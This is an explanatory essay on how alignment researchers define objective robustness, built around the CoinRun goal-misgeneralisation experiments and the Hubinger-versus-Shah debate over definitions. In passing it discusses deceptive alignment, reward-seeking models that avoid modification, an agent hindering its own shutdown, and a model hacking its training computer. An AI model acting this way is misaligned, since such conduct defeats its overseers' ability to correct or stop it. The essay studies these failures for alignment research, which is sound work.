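# Defining objective robustness: alignment with the training objective or acceptable generalisation

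## Background: competent agents that pursue the wrong goal

A trained AI agent has objective robustness, roughly, if the goal it pursues stays right in situations unlike the ones it trained on. The term comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Researchers in that field define it in two ways that do not quite agree. Both definitions respond to the same kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something its designers did not want. The best-known case comes from a simple video game.

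### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues built to measure how well trained agents perform on levels they have not seen before. Software generates each level. The player starts at the far left and has to get past lava, saws and monsters. The level ends if the player touches any of these, or after 1,000 time steps. The only reward is for collecting a single coin at the far right.

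Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on this game by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and an algorithm adjusts it to favour those that earned reward. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, too many for it to succeed by memorising a sequence of key presses. For the test levels, the researchers changed only the coin's position, placing it at a random spot the agent could reach instead of always at the far end.

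The agent mostly ignored the coin and kept clearing obstacles until it reached the right-hand end of the level. It sometimes hit the coin on the way by accident.

A later replication shows how much of the agent's apparent success was accidental. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a baseline script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points could easily come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and when the researchers watched it play, they saw no sign that it sought the coin. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

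These figures warrant some caution because they differ a good deal from those of the original experiment. One member of the original team confirmed to Armstrong and colleagues that it had used a different baseline. The replication also served to promote a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, where two of its authors worked. Their own agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels after a person told it which of two candidate goals was correct. Even taken at face value, that result means an agent that does pursue the coin still misses it more than a quarter of the time. A success rate is therefore rather weak evidence of what an agent is pursuing, and the comparison with the blind script is more informative.

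Koch and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels, then tested them all on levels where it was always placed randomly. They counted how often an agent died or got stuck separately from how often it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. The more often the coin was placed randomly in training, the less often the agent missed it and reached the end.

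The alignment researcher Adam Shimi commented on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021; jbkjr is Koch's handle), the forum post that accompanied the paper. He read the chart as showing that randomising 2% of levels already cut these failures to a third, and he noticed that deaths and stuck runs became more frequent. He guessed that a few random coins teach the agent to try something more complicated than running to the right, before it is able to, but he was unsure how to check that.

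Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, varied the coin's position in another way. Their agent trained on the default levels also ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle. But when they spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent trained on those levels went for coins anywhere in the level. A modest amount of variety fixed the fault in this game, partly because the experimenters knew exactly what to vary.

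### What the agent trained on and what it pursued

The base objective is the reward or loss function an agent trains on, which here is the reward for picking up the coin. The agent's training distribution consists of the levels with the coin at the far right, weighted by how often it met them, and any other situation is off-distribution. Moving the coin produces a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. This shift is small because the obstacles and controls stay the same.

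The training levels leave the intended goal ambiguous. Let R be the reward the designers gave, which is 1 when the agent first touches the coin, and let R′ be a reward that is 1 when the agent first reaches the right-hand end. On every training level R = R′, so no amount of practice on those levels could give the agent evidence about which of the two its designers meant. R′ is a proxy, an objective that matches the real one in training but may differ from it elsewhere.

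Nothing in the agent's training singled out the coin, so it may seem unfair to expect the agent to do so. Koch and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the ambiguity is the problem, since richer environments will probably contain such proxies too. They draw a loose parallel with human evolution. A drive to eat high-calorie food helped our ancestors reproduce, but it often leads to obesity in the modern world.

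Inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well, must still have tipped the agent towards the wall. The researchers hypothesise that "keep moving right" is a very simple policy in terms of actions, while going for the coin requires picking a yellow object out of the picture. That is plausible, but their CoinRun runs do not test it directly.

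An agent's behavioural objective is the goal it appears to pursue, judging by what it does. For the CoinRun agent, this is something like "get to the end of the level". Koch and colleagues interpret the idea using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. An agent that acts at random has no goal in this sense. Attributing a goal in this way implies nothing about how the agent works internally.

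The term "mesa-objective" is used for claims about a model's internals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines trained models that are themselves optimisers, meaning systems that search through possible plans or outputs and pick those that score well on some criterion represented within them. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no such search. When a trained model does run one, its internal criterion is called the mesa-objective ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"). This criterion is found by training rather than written by the programmers, and it is selected only for doing well on the training distribution.

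Their toy case is an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors or, just as reliably, to the red objects.

Nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent has a mesa-objective, and Koch and colleagues do not assume that it represents its goal explicitly. An attempt to interpret the network gave mixed results. The network outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. Earlier work on ordinary CoinRun levels had found that this estimate responded to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with the coin elsewhere, the estimate generally no longer responded positively to it. In one full run, the estimate rose far more near the right-hand wall than near the coin. They called other parts of the analysis somewhat inconclusive,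 because the network was sensitive to the coin in some way they could not identify.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher familiar with the tools, replied that the network they analysed had trained on a slightly different version of the game from the one in the test, so the shift was larger than they had realised. He still had no doubt that "trying to get to the end of the level" best described the agent. The agent's behavioural objective is fairly clear, though the mechanism behind it remains unclear.

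### Losing a skill and keeping it for the wrong end

A CoinRun agent can also fail in a more ordinary way. In their conference slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues changed the contrast of the images the agent receives, which corrupts its observations and makes its play break down. This is a failure of capability robustness, an agent's ability to keep performing well on its own behavioural objective under distribution shift. When the coin is moved, the agent still performs well on its behavioural objective, but that objective is the wrong one.

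Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's lead author, used a maze example to distinguish capability robustness from objective robustness on the podcast AXRP in February 2021. Suppose an agent trains on small mazes, earns reward for reaching the exit, and always finds a green arrow there. Its designers then put it in larger mazes with the arrow at a random place in the middle. If the agent cannot solve the larger mazes, it lacks capability robustness. If it can, it may head for the exit, as its designers hoped, or for the arrow. An agent that navigates expertly to the arrow is capability robust but not objective robust. An exit-seeker and an arrow-seeker behave identically on the small mazes, so the designers cannot tell which one they have by watching it there.

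Koch and colleagues hold that competently pursuing the wrong goal is potentially more dangerous than losing competence. An agent that has lost its skills can cause accidents, as in their example of a self-driving car that fails to brake, but they consider the damage bounded because it results only from incompetence. An agent that keeps its skills but has the wrong objective can use them to steer towards states that an incompetent agent would be unlikely to reach, and its objective may not rule out very bad ones. Greater capability makes this problem worse, although it would remedy incompetence.

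Hubinger added on AXRP that people who notice a model misbehaving can usually shut it down or retrain it, but he fears an action so bad that either would come too late.

The argument is about worst cases, so a clumsy controller in a chemical plant could still do far more damage than a capable agent that runs past a coin. The limit on the harm an inept system can do also depends on what people have put it in charge of. The experiments do not settle how often capable agents will pursue the wrong goal. Koch and colleagues write that their experiments show such failures exist but do not prove that they will occur in problems of interest. To argue that they will, the researchers rely on the general points that real tasks mostly need varied training, which builds robust skills, and that complex environments contain many proxies. Whether an agent learns to pursue a proxy then depends on inductive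 biases that are poorly understood.

### How the terms developed

The vocabulary took shape over about three years, much of it in posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. In June 2019 Hubinger and colleagues introduced the mesa-objective and the behavioural objective, and warned of a system where "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". That August *2-D Robustness*, by their co-author Mikulik (2019), treated capabilities and objectives as separate dimensions of robustness. *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020), posted on 9 November, introduced the term "objective robustness" and defined it by alignment with the base objective. The CoinRun paper followed in May 2021. On 23 June, alongside the post about their experiments, Koch and Langosco published a separate discussion of terminology, which contrasted an approach centred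 on a model's objectives with one centred on how it generalises. In July *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, by Abram Demski, another contributor to the forum, suggested that objective robustness fits better with the approach centred on generalisation. Demski at first kept a definition close to Hubinger's. After an exchange with Rohin Shah, whose view he was trying to represent, he replaced it with one that asks only for acceptable generalisation. When the CoinRun paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, its new title had "goal misgeneralization" in place of "objective robustness". Shah and colleagues used the same phrase that October, and by 2023 Armstrong and colleagues were calling CoinRun a standard challenge in goal misgeneralisation. The newer name refers to a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities under distribution shift but pursues an unintended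 goal. "Objective robustness" refers to the property such an agent lacks, and the change of name did not settle how to define that property.

Must the agent's objective match the one it trained on? Or must the agent only generalise acceptably, whatever its objective turns out to be?

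## Objective robustness as alignment with the base objective

In Hubinger's earlier definition, which Koch and Langosco quoted in June 2021, an agent is objective robust if its behavioural objective is aligned with its base objective, the one it trained on. His later definition requires that "the optimal policy for its behavioral objective is impact aligned with the base objective". A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and it is optimal for an objective if no other policy scores better. An agent is impact aligned with humans if it does nothing that we would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic.

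"Aligned objective" is hard to define without referring to optimal policies, because an agent can act badly but an objective does nothing by itself. When a reader asked what it meant for an objective to be aligned with humans, Hubinger first pointed to his definition of outer alignment, the property of a base objective that rewards what people want. A commenter then noted that the two definitions now relied on each other. Hubinger removed the circularity by asking how an agent would act if it pursued the objective perfectly.

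This also excludes mistakes caused by limited ability, which is the reason Hubinger himself gives. Aligned AI's CoinRun agent pursued the coin but often missed it. The best possible policy for "get the coin" would not miss, so those failures do not count against the agent's objective robustness.

However, the later wording doesn't say what it means for a policy to be impact aligned with a base objective, since Hubinger explains impact alignment only between an agent and humans. The natural extension is that the policy does nothing bad by the standard of the base objective. The agent then need not share the base objective exactly, and a CoinRun agent whose goal is to reach the right-hand wall would meet the definition if the coin were always there. But a reward is only a number, with no threshold below which an outcome counts as bad. In CoinRun, an agent earns 0 both for missing the coin and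 for dying in the lava before reaching it.

The two objectives are also different kinds of thing, because training uses the base objective to choose between models, while a mesa-optimiser uses its mesa-objective to choose between its own plans or outputs. Comparing them requires translating both into a common form, such as scores for what happens in the game. This is easy in CoinRun, where "touch the coin" and "reach the wall" both refer to states of the level, but it is less obvious how to do it for a model whose goals refer to its own concepts.

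### From inner alignment to impact alignment

Hubinger arranges his terms in a diagram whose arrows run one way. Solving the smaller problems solves the larger one above them, although there may be other ways to solve it. The diagram has three implications:

- Inner alignment gives objective robustness.
- Outer alignment and objective robustness together give intent alignment.
- Intent alignment and capability robustness together give impact alignment.

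Inner alignment applies only to a model that carries out its own search. Such a model is inner aligned if perfect pursuit of its mesa-objective would be impact aligned with the base objective. Because the model picks whatever scores best on its mesa-objective, the objective an observer would infer from its behaviour, its behavioural objective, should match the mesa-objective. If the mesa-objective is aligned with the base objective, the behavioural objective should be too. A model without an inner search can still be objective robust, but not through inner alignment.

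An agent is intent aligned if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective is impact aligned with humans. A base objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. So if the reward measures what people care about, and the agent's behavioural objective is aligned with the reward, then pursuing that objective perfectly should not harm people.

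The last step needs capability robustness because real agents do not pursue their objectives perfectly. An agent with a harmless objective can still cause a disaster through incompetence in a new situation. If it also performs well on its objective there, its actual behaviour should be safe. Hubinger says explicitly that outer and inner alignment alone are not enough to ensure this, because they give an agent the right intent but not necessarily competence.

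Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, doubted that the scheme needs objective robustness as a separate idea. He would treat the human designer as the first optimiser, which makes the whole agent a mesa-optimiser and its behavioural objective its mesa-objective. If that agent builds a sub-agent, the same problem comes up one level down. Hubinger accepted this view as valid but did not find it helpful. A model comes out of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its loss, and he does not think gradient descent is trying to do anything. He also uses "mesa-optimiser" in a narrow sense, so plenty of agents could fail at objective robustness without being mesa-optimisers.

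### What the scheme offers

The best argument for the scheme is that it clearly classifies the most worrying failures. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training because doing so protects some other objective. Hubinger rules out a failure of capability robustness, since the model's skills are intact and it is trying to do the wrong thing. He also argues that the base objective is not at fault, which leaves a failure of objective robustness, and more narrowly of inner alignment if deception requires an inner search. By contrast, a model trained to maximise the number of paperclips may pursue its base objective faithfully. That failure is one of outer alignment, because no amount of data would make the objective match what people want.

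These diagnoses call for different work, since better reward design would help with the paperclip model but not the deceptive one. Under this scheme, a designer who gets the reward right still has to make sure that the model pursues what the reward measures, including in situations it wasn't trained on, which a researcher who thinks only about the reward could miss.

This definition also sets an ambitious target. Koch and Langosco note that a model meeting it would robustly try to do the right thing. That matters more as agents get more capable. Mikulik pointed out that an agent whose skills generalise but whose objective does not might hinder attempts to shut it down, if its skills extend to such situations. An agent that is trying to do what its designers want has no motive to do this, even in situations they failed to foresee.

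Demski observes in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* that Hubinger's scheme reflects a belief that the most important cases of catastrophic behaviour are intentional, meaning that they come from a misaligned objective. The scheme is less useful to someone who expects the worst harm to come from mistakes, or from a collection of habits that don't amount to any particular objective.

### Recovering an objective from behaviour

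Applying any of this requires knowing the agent's behavioural objective. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues formally defined it as the objective that "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour, usually assuming that the agent acts optimally or close to it. Hubinger suggests imagining this with infinite data, but that does not settle what "perfect" means. Harris knew of no definition, even in the reward modelling paper that introduced the phrase.

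Koch and Langosco argue that both ways of filling in the definition go wrong. Suppose first that perfect inverse reinforcement learning takes the agent's behaviour to be optimal. Then it can always succeed trivially. Write π(s) for the action the agent takes in situation s, and define a reward R_π by

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

This objective rewards the agent for doing whatever it does. The 2019 paper already acknowledged that even a bottle cap has an objective in this sense, which is to behave like a bottle cap, and that knowing this is neither interesting nor useful.

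Using R_π as the agent's objective makes capability robustness trivial, because the agent always scores perfectly on R_π, both on and off distribution. When the CoinRun agent broke down under altered contrast, it seemed to have lost skill. Under R_π, though, it was still performing perfectly, because its objective included stumbling into hazards whenever the colours looked odd.

Hubinger's implications still hold for R_π, but they become almost trivial. The optimal policy for R_π is the agent's actual policy, so intent alignment means that the actual policy is safe, which is the same as impact alignment. Every ordinary mistake also becomes a failure of objective robustness. Koch and Langosco add that anyone who knew this objective completely would know what the model does in every situation, and so would already know whether it was safe.

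Even if capability robustness is measured against the base objective instead, each loss of skill still counts as a wrong objective. An incapable model behaves differently from one that pursues the base objective well, so its behavioural objective differs too.

If perfect inverse reinforcement learning corrects for the agent's mistakes and biases, the recovered objective would be closer to what the agent is trying to do. The agent could also fall short of it, which is what Hubinger needs. But someone then has to decide what is a bias and what is a strange preference. For example, an agent that jumps up and down against a wall might be stuck, or it might like jumping there.

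This problem is theoretical as well as practical. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) described an agent by two hidden parts, a reward function R and a planner p that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer who sees the agent's policy π tries to find a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that such a planner exists for any policy and any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π.

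One might hope to throw out silly pairs by preferring simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails as well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that explains the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and the silly pairs contain little else, so they come out among the simplest. One of them is R_π with a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, which is the bottle-cap objective again. Any sensible pair also has a twin of about the same complexity with both signs reversed. An agent that wants to reach the wall and plans well behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid the wall and plans as badly as possible. (The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could rig a language to make any chosen pair short.)

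Their subject was human preferences, but the theorem on planners and rewards covers any policy. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that the observer cannot derive from behaviour alone. They also note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. That probably explains why nobody has much trouble interpreting the agent's behaviour in CoinRun. An agent that can time a jump over a moving saw could surely touch a stationary coin, so observers conclude that it was not trying to. The formal definition does not allow for this sort of judgement, which will be less dependable for agents whose weaknesses are very different from ours.

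If the only evidence is a finite set of observations, such as the agent's behaviour in training, many objectives fit it, as on the default CoinRun levels. OpenAI describes a more recent example, "reward-seeking", on its alignment blog. A reward-seeking model represents whatever is grading it and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. It may value the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding modification. Both kinds of model would please the grader, so an observer who saw only that could not tell them apart.

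### The line between skill and objective

Capability robustness and objective robustness are therefore not the two independent dimensions they seemed to be. Koch and Langosco grant that one could call even the CoinRun result a failure to learn the skill of pursuing coins. They find it more natural to describe the agent as good at avoiding obstacles and running to the end. That description does seem more natural, but a definition ought to rest on a stricter standard. A commenter on their post went further, claiming that every robustness failure could count as a failure of objective robustness, and asked for a counterexample.

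Koch and Langosco think failures lie on a spectrum, from an agent whose skills collapse to one that competently pursues something unwanted. Shah had already given another reason not to divide them sharply. He expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between gains in skill and gains in the objective.

A spectrum is still useful because it distinguishes clear cases, such as an agent that falls into every pit and one that runs past the coin. But it creates a problem for Hubinger's implications, which treat the two properties as separate requirements that a designer could meet one at a time. If the boundary depends on what the observer considers a bias, the same failure can be classified either way.

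Demski suggested redefining intent alignment in terms of the mesa-objective, because a behavioural objective depends on what the system accomplishes and so makes intent a matter of impact. "Inner robustness", the ability to keep pursuing the mesa-objective well under distribution shift, would replace capability robustness. Outer and inner alignment would then directly imply intent alignment, and objective robustness would no longer appear in the diagram, which Demski thought was a bit of a shame.

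This avoids inverse reinforcement learning, but only for models that have a mesa-objective. One commenter on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* did not expect strict mesa-optimisers to appear in practice and wanted a notion of intent that also covers messy, competing drives and heuristics. The commenter argued that humans could not act intentionally if doing so required a strict mesa-objective. Koch and Langosco add that a powerful system might run on a complex mix of heuristics that worked in training, in which case describing it as having an objective would do little to help predict its behaviour. They think the objective-centred approach is most promising where models plan around goals they represent internally and researchers can work out how they do so.

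### The experimenter who can vary everything

A more direct reply to the worry that many objectives fit the same behaviour is to observe the agent in other environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an experimenter who can do this. The agent moves between finitely many states and has a fixed reward for arriving at each. The experimenter chooses the environment's dynamics (the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another) and then sees the agent's optimal policy there.

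Each such experiment cuts down the list of possible rewards. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy π, P_a the same table when it always takes action a, I the identity matrix, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Then π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

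These conditions mean that the agent could not do better in any state by taking action a once and then returning to its policy. For a known environment and policy, they are linear inequalities in R, and any reward that violates one is ruled out. Moving the coin in CoinRun rules out rewards in a similar way.

Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can freely choose the dynamics can recover the reward as fully as possible with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. The remaining ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding the same constant to all of them never changes what the agent should do. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), for example, are equivalent. The one exception is an agent with the same reward everywhere, which Amin and Singh do not require the method to recognise. Such an agent has no reason to prefer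 any action, so it can behave like an agent with any goal.

Harris brought this result into the discussion under *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* because he was worried about how to test capability robustness. Suppose the experiments so far are consistent with objectives X, Y and Z, and a researcher checks how well the agent does at X in new conditions. If it does badly, it may have lost a skill, or it may never have been pursuing X. Harris proposed to define the mesa-objective as whatever objective fits the agent's actions in every physically possible environment, and the behavioural objective as whatever fits them in the environments actually tried. The mesa-objective would then be a stable fact about the agent, and the theorem seemed to guarantee that it exists.

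He listed three caveats: the states and actions are the same in every environment, there are finitely many of them, and the agent's policy is optimal. The theorem also assumes, less visibly, that reward depends on states rather than actions. The bottle-cap objective rewards actions, so it is not among the candidates, and we cannot conclude from the theorem that experiments would eliminate it.

The most serious problem here is the assumption of optimal behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss Amin and Singh's result and describe a further ambiguity that arises when the agent is not optimal. Observing the agent in more environments may not remove this ambiguity. In their setting, even an observer who knows exactly what the agent does in every state cannot separate its goals from its biases. Objective robustness is meant for agents that make mistakes, and Hubinger introduced optimal policies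 to set those mistakes aside. A theorem that assumes the agent makes no mistakes is therefore of limited use to him.

Koch raised a different objection, that nobody can move an agent unchanged from one environment to another, because the boundary between agent and environment depends on how we describe them. Harris agreed that the boundary is a useful fiction but thought a definition needs one, since otherwise we can't say whose mesa-objective we mean. Demski saw little difficulty during training, when the designer controls both the agent and the environment. He doubted that anyone could check every environment, so he thought strong guarantees would need reasoning about the worst case. Harris seems right about a game like CoinRun, but Koch's objection has more force for a system that runs on networked computers and can change its surroundings.

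Later in the thread, Harris withdrew his definitions. He stood by his reasoning but had concluded that he had swapped the two terms. He now thought the behavioural objective should be the one that fits the agent's actions in all possible environments, because that is the closest match to perfect inverse reinforcement learning. A mesa-objective can conflict with what the agent does. For example, evolution produced humans who may have something like happiness as their goal, yet they often do things that do not make them happy.

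This example also counts against the first of Hubinger's implications. If a mesa-optimiser can act against its own mesa-objective, its behavioural objective may differ from its mesa-objective, so alignment of one does not guarantee alignment of the other. The implication holds only if the objective recovered from the agent's behaviour leaves out its lapses, which requires a theory of what a lapse is.

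Under the reversed definitions, the behavioural objective may be empty. Harris noted that even after every possible experiment, the only reward consistent with everything the agent did might be a constant one. The agent might then have no coherent goal, or it might coherently pursue different goals in different environments. He therefore thought it a mistake to speak of "the" mesa-objective of an agent without specifying a set of environments. This suggests testing whether a non-constant reward explains the agent's behaviour across every experiment within a given set of environments.

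Koch took the idea of a limited set from machine-learning research on robustness, where engineers optimise an agent's worst performance over a "perturbation set" of possible environments. He wanted the mesa-objective to be relative to such a set and to be a function of the model's internal features. This is more practical than testing every environment. Amin and Singh show that when an experimenter can choose only from a limited set of environments, picking the most informative experiment at each step is close to optimal.

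Demski was not convinced that a perturbation set would contain the shift that matters in the real world. Someone would at least have to show that the set was broad enough, and he suspected that anyone who could do so would understand the problem well enough to frame it differently. His doubt seems justified, because the default CoinRun levels are also a set of environments, and an observer who saw only those levels would have inferred that the agent's objective was to get the coin.

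### What an optimal policy leaves out

Even if somebody has found the behavioural objective, Hubinger's definition depends on that objective's optimal policy, which may not be unique. If the objective is constant, every policy is optimal, including catastrophic ones.

A reader of Hubinger's post asked how strongly the agent is supposed to optimise. A weak robot that wants to beat someone at chess looks for good moves, while a stronger one with the same goal might work out how to drug its opponent's tea. One could ask whether the objective is safe given the abilities and opportunities the agent will actually have, or whether it is safe however powerfully the agent pursues it. Hubinger's definition uses the optimal policy, so it applies the second test. The weak robot therefore isn't intent aligned, even though it may never hurt anyone. This standard is sensible for agents that will become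 more capable, but it is harsh on others.

An almost optimal policy can still be catastrophic. Suppose a controller for a chemical plant earns one point for each hour of safe running, up to 10,000 hours. The objective passes Hubinger's test because the optimal policy never blows up the plant. But a policy that blows it up in the final hour earns 99.99% of the points, which counts as performing well by most standards. Intent alignment and capability robustness therefore guarantee safety only if "performs well" means well enough to rule out every catastrophe, which cannot always be judged from the score.

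The same gap appears earlier in the argument. Outer alignment only covers models that perform optimally on the base objective. An objective-robust agent may not do so, since its optimal policy only has to avoid what is bad under that objective. The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that is decent but not optimal.

Another commenter asked about a well-meaning AI researcher who unknowingly builds a dangerous system and causes a catastrophe. By Hubinger's last implication, the researcher must lack capability robustness, but the commenter could not see in what sense. One can reply that the researcher did badly by their own goals in an unfamiliar situation, which is what the definition covers, but then "capability" has to include foreseeing every serious consequence of one's actions. The commenter also pointed to the no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory, which imply that no agent can do well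 in every conceivable new situation. Either the range of situations has to be limited somehow, or the agent has to notice when it cannot cope and fail gracefully.

Hubinger explained "perfect training and infinite data" as optimal performance on every data point the model ever encounters. A reader raised the most technical objection, which is that the model will only ever encounter finitely many data points, so it could pass by memorising the right answers. Hubinger did not want to extend the requirement to everything the model *could* encounter, which he considered stronger than he needed and harder to define. He required only that the model give the optimal answer to every input it actually receives, in use as well as in training.

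That deals with the model's impact but not its intent. A lookup table with the right answer to every question anyone ever asks does no harm if the right answers are harmless, but perfect inverse reinforcement learning would also take in the table's answers to questions nobody asks, which could be anything. Outer alignment requires *all* optimal models to be intent aligned, so, as another commenter pointed out, if a memorising model never is, no base objective can be outer aligned and the second implication never applies.

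In the same exchange, Hubinger conceded that the original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept in such cases. Objective robustness has the same problem, because an agent's objective can't be aligned with the base objective where the base objective is undefined. The CoinRun reward, for example, is defined for touching a coin inside a game and assigns no score to anything an agent might do outside one.

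## Objective robustness as acceptable generalisation

Under Hubinger's definition, the base objective has to be correct in every situation the agent might meet, including ones where nobody has checked its scores. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, instead wants "strong performance in normal situations" and "acceptable behavior in all situations". Normal situations are those that resemble training. In other situations, the agent may do its job badly or not at all, as long as it never does anything catastrophic.

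Koch and Langosco call this the generalisation-focused approach and Hubinger's the objective-focused approach. Shah prefers the generalisation-focused approach, but he pointed out that his support was not independent evidence for Koch and Langosco's account, because they had drawn on his talks and comments.

The slides for Shah's talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* describe the danger he has in mind. In this scenario, a neural network trained on diverse tasks develops general skills. When the world changes, such as at the start of a pandemic, the network uses its general reasoning to adapt. It continues to have a large effect on the world but no longer does what people want. The scenario applies whether or not the network has an explicit goal. The network could be a deceptive model waiting for its chance, or a collection of habits that worked in training but now competently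 produce the wrong result.

The second requirement matters because some mistakes are irreversible. In *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a simplified case in which no single decision can do much damage. He explains that distribution shift is then no longer a serious worry. The system may behave poorly for a while after its inputs change, but its developers can keep retraining it on the new data until it adapts, so average performance is enough. Shah's demand for acceptable behaviour everywhere is meant for systems that could do lasting harm before anyone retrains them.

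Outer alignment also becomes a smaller task. A base objective now counts as outer aligned if it produces the behaviour people want on the training distribution, the only place designers can routinely check. However, Koch and Langosco treat outer alignment as a property of the training objective, data, training setup and model together, rather than of the reward alone. A commenter on a later post by Demski would probably have disliked this, because he wanted each subproblem of alignment to involve only one or a few components so that separate teams could work independently.

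Another reader asked whether it would be a failure of outer alignment if a model hacked the computer it was training on and started doing catastrophic things over the internet. Under a literal reading of the new definition it seems to be, since the behaviour occurs during training, though no one would fix it by rewriting the reward. The label is awkward, but the case is still covered, because "all situations" includes the ones in training.

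### One chart for two approaches

On 26 July 2021, Demski followed *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* with a post that tried to put both approaches on one chart. At first the approaches seemed to need the same three properties and to differ only in how they grouped them. Hubinger's approach combines outer alignment and objective robustness into intent alignment, then adds capability robustness. The other combines objective robustness and capability robustness into robustness as a whole, then adds outer alignment.

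That turned out to be too simple, because the two sides also define the ingredients differently. In his revised chart Demski replaced outer alignment, on the generalisation-focused route, with "on-distribution alignment", and set out two steps:

- If an agent performs well on its behavioural objective, and that objective is aligned with the base objective even under distribution shift, then the agent performs well on the base objective in a wide range of circumstances. Demski calls this robustness.
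- If the agent is robust and the base objective is aligned with people on the training distribution, then the agent's behaviour is aligned with people in general.

Demski liked this approach because it doesn't require assuming that the agent contains an inner optimiser, and because it can use statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when good performance on training data carries over to new data.

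But the second step doesn't follow. On-distribution alignment guarantees only that the base objective is right for situations like those in training. Suppose no training level contains a person, so the designers never thought to penalise running into one. In levels with people, an agent could keep collecting coins perfectly, and so be robust by this definition, while knocking people over. To rule this out, the base objective would have to be right for the new levels too, which Shah's approach was meant not to require.

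### What training cannot tell the agent

Demski noticed a related problem in the first step. Objective robustness, as he had defined it, depends on the base objective's values off distribution. But with current training methods, only its values on the training data can affect the agent, so it is unclear how the agent could learn the rest.

Suppose two teams train the same network on CoinRun from the same random starting point. One team rewards the agent for touching the coin (R), and the other rewards it for reaching the right-hand end (R′). Because R = R′ on every training level, every update is the same and the teams end up with identical agents. If those agents pursue the right-hand end rather than the coin, Hubinger's definition makes the second team's agent objective robust and the first team's not, although no test could tell the two agents apart.

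This is consistent, because a definition can refer to something outside the agent. But the example shows that training on those levels cannot secure the property on its own. If the first team gets an agent that goes for coins everywhere, the extra information came from somewhere other than the reward's values in training.

Improving the reward doesn't help if the reward changes only in situations the agent never trains on. Shah and colleagues stressed in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent may pursue an undesired goal even when the designers' specification is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point and attributes the failure to a limited amount of training data. A flawed specification can make the problem worse, since an agent may learn from a bad reward and then also generalise badly.

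In CoinRun, the experimenters can at least find the right answer, because the reward is a short piece of code that they can run on levels the agent has never seen. A learned reward model offers no such check. *GIFT* (2026), a robotics paper, warns that reward functions learned from human input may assign arbitrary or misleading values to states outside their training data. Nobody should want a robot's goals to match those values. Hubinger could reply that such a reward isn't outer aligned, so his scheme already excludes it. That is correct, but someone then has to establish that the reward is right everywhere before objective robustness is worth having.

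### More data and better biases

Demski listed two ways the missing information might reach the agent. One is to make sure that training leads to the correct generalisation, by using enough data, suitable inductive biases, or probably both.

Data alone cannot determine which generalisations are acceptable. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves this by counting. Suppose a task has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the right output for m of the inputs. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and at any unseen input those functions divide equally among the k outputs. In the paper's example there are 19 inputs and 19 outputs, and the learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and exactly as many of them send 0 to 9 as send it to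 0, which is the natural guess.

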